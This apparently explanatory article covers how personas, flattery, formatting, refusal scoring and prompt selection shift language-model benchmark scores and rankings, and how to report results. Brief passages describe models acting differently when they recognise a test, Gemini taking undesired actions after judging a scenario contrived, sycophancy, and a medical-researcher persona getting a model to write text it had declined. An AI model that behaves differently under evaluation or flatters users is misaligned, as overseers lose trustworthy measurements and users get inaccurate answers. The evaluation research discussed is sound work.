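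Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, gives every model the same instructions without worked examples and publishes the prompts in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One prompt, for a test built from long office projects, begins "You are an AI agent working on a specific task", which gives the model a role without praising it or claiming it is skilled.

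Developers' tables comparing their models with rivals are less uniform. In its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, Google ran its own model with default sampling settings and took most rivals' scores from their developers' reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also takes most rivals' scores from published results. If the companies used different prompts, the differences between scores in these tables may partly reflect the prompts.

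Developers report the effect of the system prompt for some safety tests. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on its website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, and through its developer interface with no system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better on the website.

Official guidance is recent. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, noting that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at independent testers.

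### Typical use and maximum ability

A test meant to show how a model performs in typical use should copy the conditions of that use, including any persona. If a company runs a tax chatbot with the system prompt "You are an expert in tax law", a test of that chatbot should include the prompt. If most people use a model without a persona, adding one would measure performance that few users experience.

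An evaluator may instead want to know the most a model can do. Trying to find this out is called elicitation, and it matters most for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that without elicitation, evaluators may greatly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from a model. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have repeatedly discovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

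Evaluators have good reason to try strong prompts, including inflated ones. If a model gives useful help with a weapon only when told it is a world-class chemist, an evaluator who leaves out that framing will miss the danger. Personas take almost no effort to try, and a malicious user could try them too.

The argument doesn't justify comparing one model's best result with another's ordinary result. If a company tries fifty prompts on its own model and one on a rival, part of the gap in scores reflects the company's effort. The International Network says evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria but may sometimes vary the prompts, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model can do. When prompts vary, a fair comparison requires evaluators to put similar effort into writing each model's prompts and to disclose how much.

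Elicitation also doesn't require flattery. The AI Security Institute's examples include access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, but not praise. Tools and supporting software can affect scores far more than any persona has in the benchmark experiments. Lambert cites one environment from the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with hand-built software around it. An evaluator with limited time would probably learn more by improving the software than by adding praise to the prompt. Because a persona sometimes lowers scores, evaluators looking for a model's maximum score should also test it without one.

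### How two models can swap places

If a persona raised every model's score by 3 points, the ranking would stay the same. Rankings change when the effects are unequal. Suppose model A leads model B without a persona, with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, and the persona changes those scores by $e_A$ and $e_B$. Model B overtakes when

$$e_B-e_A > s_A-s_B.$$

In the example below, a "world-class expert" prompt lowers A's score by 1.0 points and raises B's by 0.6. The two effects differ by 1.6 points, more than A's original lead of 1.0.

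| Comparison | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both without a persona | 80.0% | 79.0% | A by 1.0 |
| Both with the persona | 79.0% | 79.6% | B by 0.6 |
| Each with its better prompt | 80.0% | 79.6% | A by 0.4 |

Each row is a defensible comparison, but a different model wins in the second. The example assumes the gaps are real, which would be hard to establish. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, reliably detecting the 0.4-point gap would take more than 70,000 questions.

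Flattery reversed the ranking of two models in an experiment by Dobariya and Kumar. When the prompt had no opening phrase, GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% and GPT-4o scored 81.3%. With a flattering opening, GPT-5-nano fell to 78.1% and GPT-4o to 80.8%. The gap without flattery was only about six of the 570 questions, so the original order may have been luck. GPT-5-nano's loss also almost disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning.

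Other changes to a prompt can also alter rankings. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models with five prompting methods, none of which was a persona. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% under the standard prompt. When each model was given its best method, Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4%. Rankings changed on five of the study's seven benchmarks.

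Much of the change on MMLU-Pro came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. That request alone brought Claude, which was running without its reasoning mode, to 79.7% and left o3 Mini, which reasons anyway, at 76.2%. A persona could reorder a leaderboard in the same way just by leading one model to write out its working.

### Formatting and unreadable answers

Before most of the persona studies, researchers knew that tiny changes in a prompt could reverse a comparison. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between equivalent formats. Across more than 50 tasks and several models, the average difference was about 10 points.

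Sclar and colleagues also checked how often changing the format reversed which model scored higher. They compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When one led by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. So even a statistically significant lead in one format may not hold in another. These models are old, and the size of the effects may not apply to current ones.

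Formatting can still cause very large scoring errors. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of Taiwan with four-option questions. Its system prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, the first character in a traditional Chinese series used like A, B, C and D. Mistral-Large-675B copied the example and answered in Chinese characters, which the scoring program couldn't read. The model scored 58.2% and came last. After the example was removed and the prompt named the letters A to D instead, the model scored 83.9% and came first.

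With the same prompt, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost only 17 of its 60,389 answers. If the prompt had harmed every model equally, the ranking would not have changed. Huang and colleagues now publish the share of readable answers beside each accuracy score. Persona experiments need the same check, since a role can also change an answer's format.

Such large reversals may be unusual. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under prompts that ranged from generic to specific. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by up to seven places because many mid-table scores were close together. Changing the prompt was therefore unlikely to make a weak model look strong, but it could easily reorder models of similar ability.

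### Choosing the winning prompt on the test

A developer may try several personas on a benchmark and publish the highest score. That score partly reflects luck, and it can't be compared fairly with the scores of models that got only one attempt.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured how much the choice of prompt can affect a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The leaderboard lets developers specify their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed its rank meaningfully. The researchers point out that a developer could cause this distortion without bad intent, by reporting whatever had worked best during development.

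The International Network calls tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing a benchmark into a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, including rejected ones.

These percentages are a starting point, and they work badly for a small benchmark. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions. If a persona changes whether the model is right on 20% of them, a single run can reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more. Choosing the persona with other graduate-level science questions would be better, because all 198 GPQA Diamond questions could then be kept for the final test.

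Even a prompt chosen on separate data may not stay the best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions changed, especially when researchers had a small testing budget. A company that gets its best score with a "world-class physicist" persona in one test therefore has little assurance that the same persona will score highest in the next.

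### Refusals scored as errors

Simple accuracy scoring gives no marks for a refusal or a wrong answer, though the two indicate different things about a model. The effect can be large, as it was for Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Anthropic's current public model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that separate safety programs blocked many science questions before they reached the model.

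The testing company Vals AI scored the model's GPQA Diamond results in two ways that differed only in how they treated blocked questions. When a weaker Claude model answered those questions, the score was 93.18%, the second highest on the benchmark. When they counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

That case didn't involve a persona, but personas can also cause refusals, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field. They can prevent refusals too, as when the role of medical researcher led a model to write a case study it had otherwise declined. Evaluators can distinguish these effects from changes in ability by reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

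### Confidence and admissions of ignorance

Inflated framing might also make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know something. A person described as the best scientist in the world might seem less likely to say "I'm not sure", and a model playing that character might say it less often too. Simple accuracy scoring would reward this change, as this invented example with 100 questions shows.

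| Prompt | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Inflated framing | 66 | 34 | 0 |

Here the model guesses on the 30 questions it had left unanswered and gets six right. Its accuracy rises by 6 points, but its wrong answers more than triple. Someone relying on the model for medical information would probably prefer the version that left those questions unanswered.

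Anthropic reports a trade-off of this kind between two models. On factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score on a measure that counts both was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't involve a persona, but it shows why Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and hallucination rate separately on its test of factual knowledge.

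The persona experiments described so far provide no direct evidence that expert or inflated prompts make models less likely to admit ignorance. The refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that these prompts could even make models more likely to admit it, at least when the role doesn't match the question.

Benchmark scores also don't show whether role-framing prompts raise confidence without raising accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a persona raised a model's average stated confidence from 80% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 78%. The model's overconfidence would grow from 2 points to 12, but its benchmark score would stay the same.

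The closest evidence is about tone. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, expert roles made answers seem more expert without improving their rated accuracy, which could mislead a reader. But the detailed roles also led to more caveats, so an answer can sound expert without claiming certainty. To test confidence, researchers could ask the model for a probability with every answer, with and without the persona.

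### Flattering a model and being flattered by it

Flattering a model means praising it in the prompt. Sycophancy is the model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The two are easy to confuse because both involve flattery, but either can occur without the other. A user can call a model brilliant and still get a blunt correction, and a model can praise a bad idea from a user who hasn't flattered it.

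Praise might still cause sycophancy, because a model trained on human conversation could respond to a compliment with warmth and agreement, as people often do. Patel and colleagues' mixed results on encouragement give this only weak support, since they measure how positive the model's feedback was, not whether it sacrificed accuracy to please someone.

The flattery experiments by Dobariya and Kumar don't show whether praise causes sycophancy either, because their multiple-choice questions didn't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. A direct test would use questions that the model normally answers correctly and add a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B." Researchers would count how often the model adopts the wrong answer with no praise, with praise in the system prompt, and with a neutral sentence of similar length. If praise causes sycophancy,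 the model should adopt the wrong answer more often with praise than in either of the other conditions. The test should also include correct suggestions, because a model that became more likely to reject any suggestion would look less sycophantic without being more accurate.

A mid-2026 study by participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, found some evidence that a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They tested 14 models on honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy, using 26 rewordings of each user message that ranged from typos to changes of sentiment. Judge models scored the replies. The results were very noisy. More capable models were not consistently steadier, and larger changes in wording didn't consistently have larger effects.

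Models were more sycophantic when the message presented the situation as hypothetical, which was the clearest pattern. The effect was smaller in more capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. Rewording the message also changed almost every model's score on the sycophancy test more than repeating the original message did.

The study was a five-day project with only seven original messages across the three tests and four replies per rewording, so its inconsistent results can't show that the other rewordings have no effect. The participants also didn't vary the system prompt, which they listed as a next step, so the results provide little evidence about personas placed there.

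### Prompts that reveal a test

A strange or exaggerated prompt could also be a cue to a model that it is being tested. Few ordinary users call a model the best scientist in the world and then ask it a multiple-choice question. If the model behaves differently when tested, its score will be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

The multiple-choice format probably makes a test recognisable even without inflated framing, and recognising the test is unlikely to change a model's answer to a chemistry question. Recognition is a greater concern in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive someone. None of the persona experiments described so far measured whether inflated framing makes a model more likely to recognise a test.

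A model also doesn't necessarily behave better when it recognises that a scenario is contrived. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning that a scenario was contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes made such actions more common. Gemini often appeared to treat the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. An exaggerated persona that made a scenario seem artificial could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

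Evaluators sometimes reveal the test in the prompt. The Artificial Analysis prompt for office projects, for example, says that the workplace is simulated. The International Network advises evaluators to report when a model says it is being tested and discuss how this may have affected the results. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Checking whether a persona changes how often a model mentions being tested would therefore be useful, but it couldn't rule out an effect.

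### What to report with a score

Most of these problems become visible if evaluators publish a little more than one number. A score obtained with a persona should come with the following information:

1. **The exact prompt.** This includes the system prompt, the user message, any worked examples and any default text that the testing software adds. "We used an expert persona" isn't enough, because a plain job title and a paragraph of praise may have different effects.
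2. **A baseline with no persona.** The baseline system prompt should be empty where the model allows it, because a default line may already contain praise.
3. **Several wordings.** Evaluators should choose them before seeing the results and include both plain and inflated versions. They should also state how many they tried.
4. **A range of scores.** Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range across plausible formats in 2023. The average should appear beside it, because the lowest and highest scores are partly luck.

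Refusals and unreadable answers should appear separately from wrong answers. For a comparison between models, every model should go through the same procedure.

Repeating a full test with several prompt wordings can be expensive. Lambert puts the cost of thoroughly running a modern set of tests for AI agents at more than $100,000. Evaluators could run the full test with one plain prompt and try the other wordings on a random sample of tasks large enough to detect an effect that matters.

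For model B in the earlier example, such a report might read: "79.0% with no system prompt; 78.1% to 79.6% across five expert personas, averaging 78.8%; 0.4% of answers refused and 0.1% unreadable under every prompt." Someone who saw only the 79.6% would think the persona had helped, although the five personas slightly lowered the score on average.
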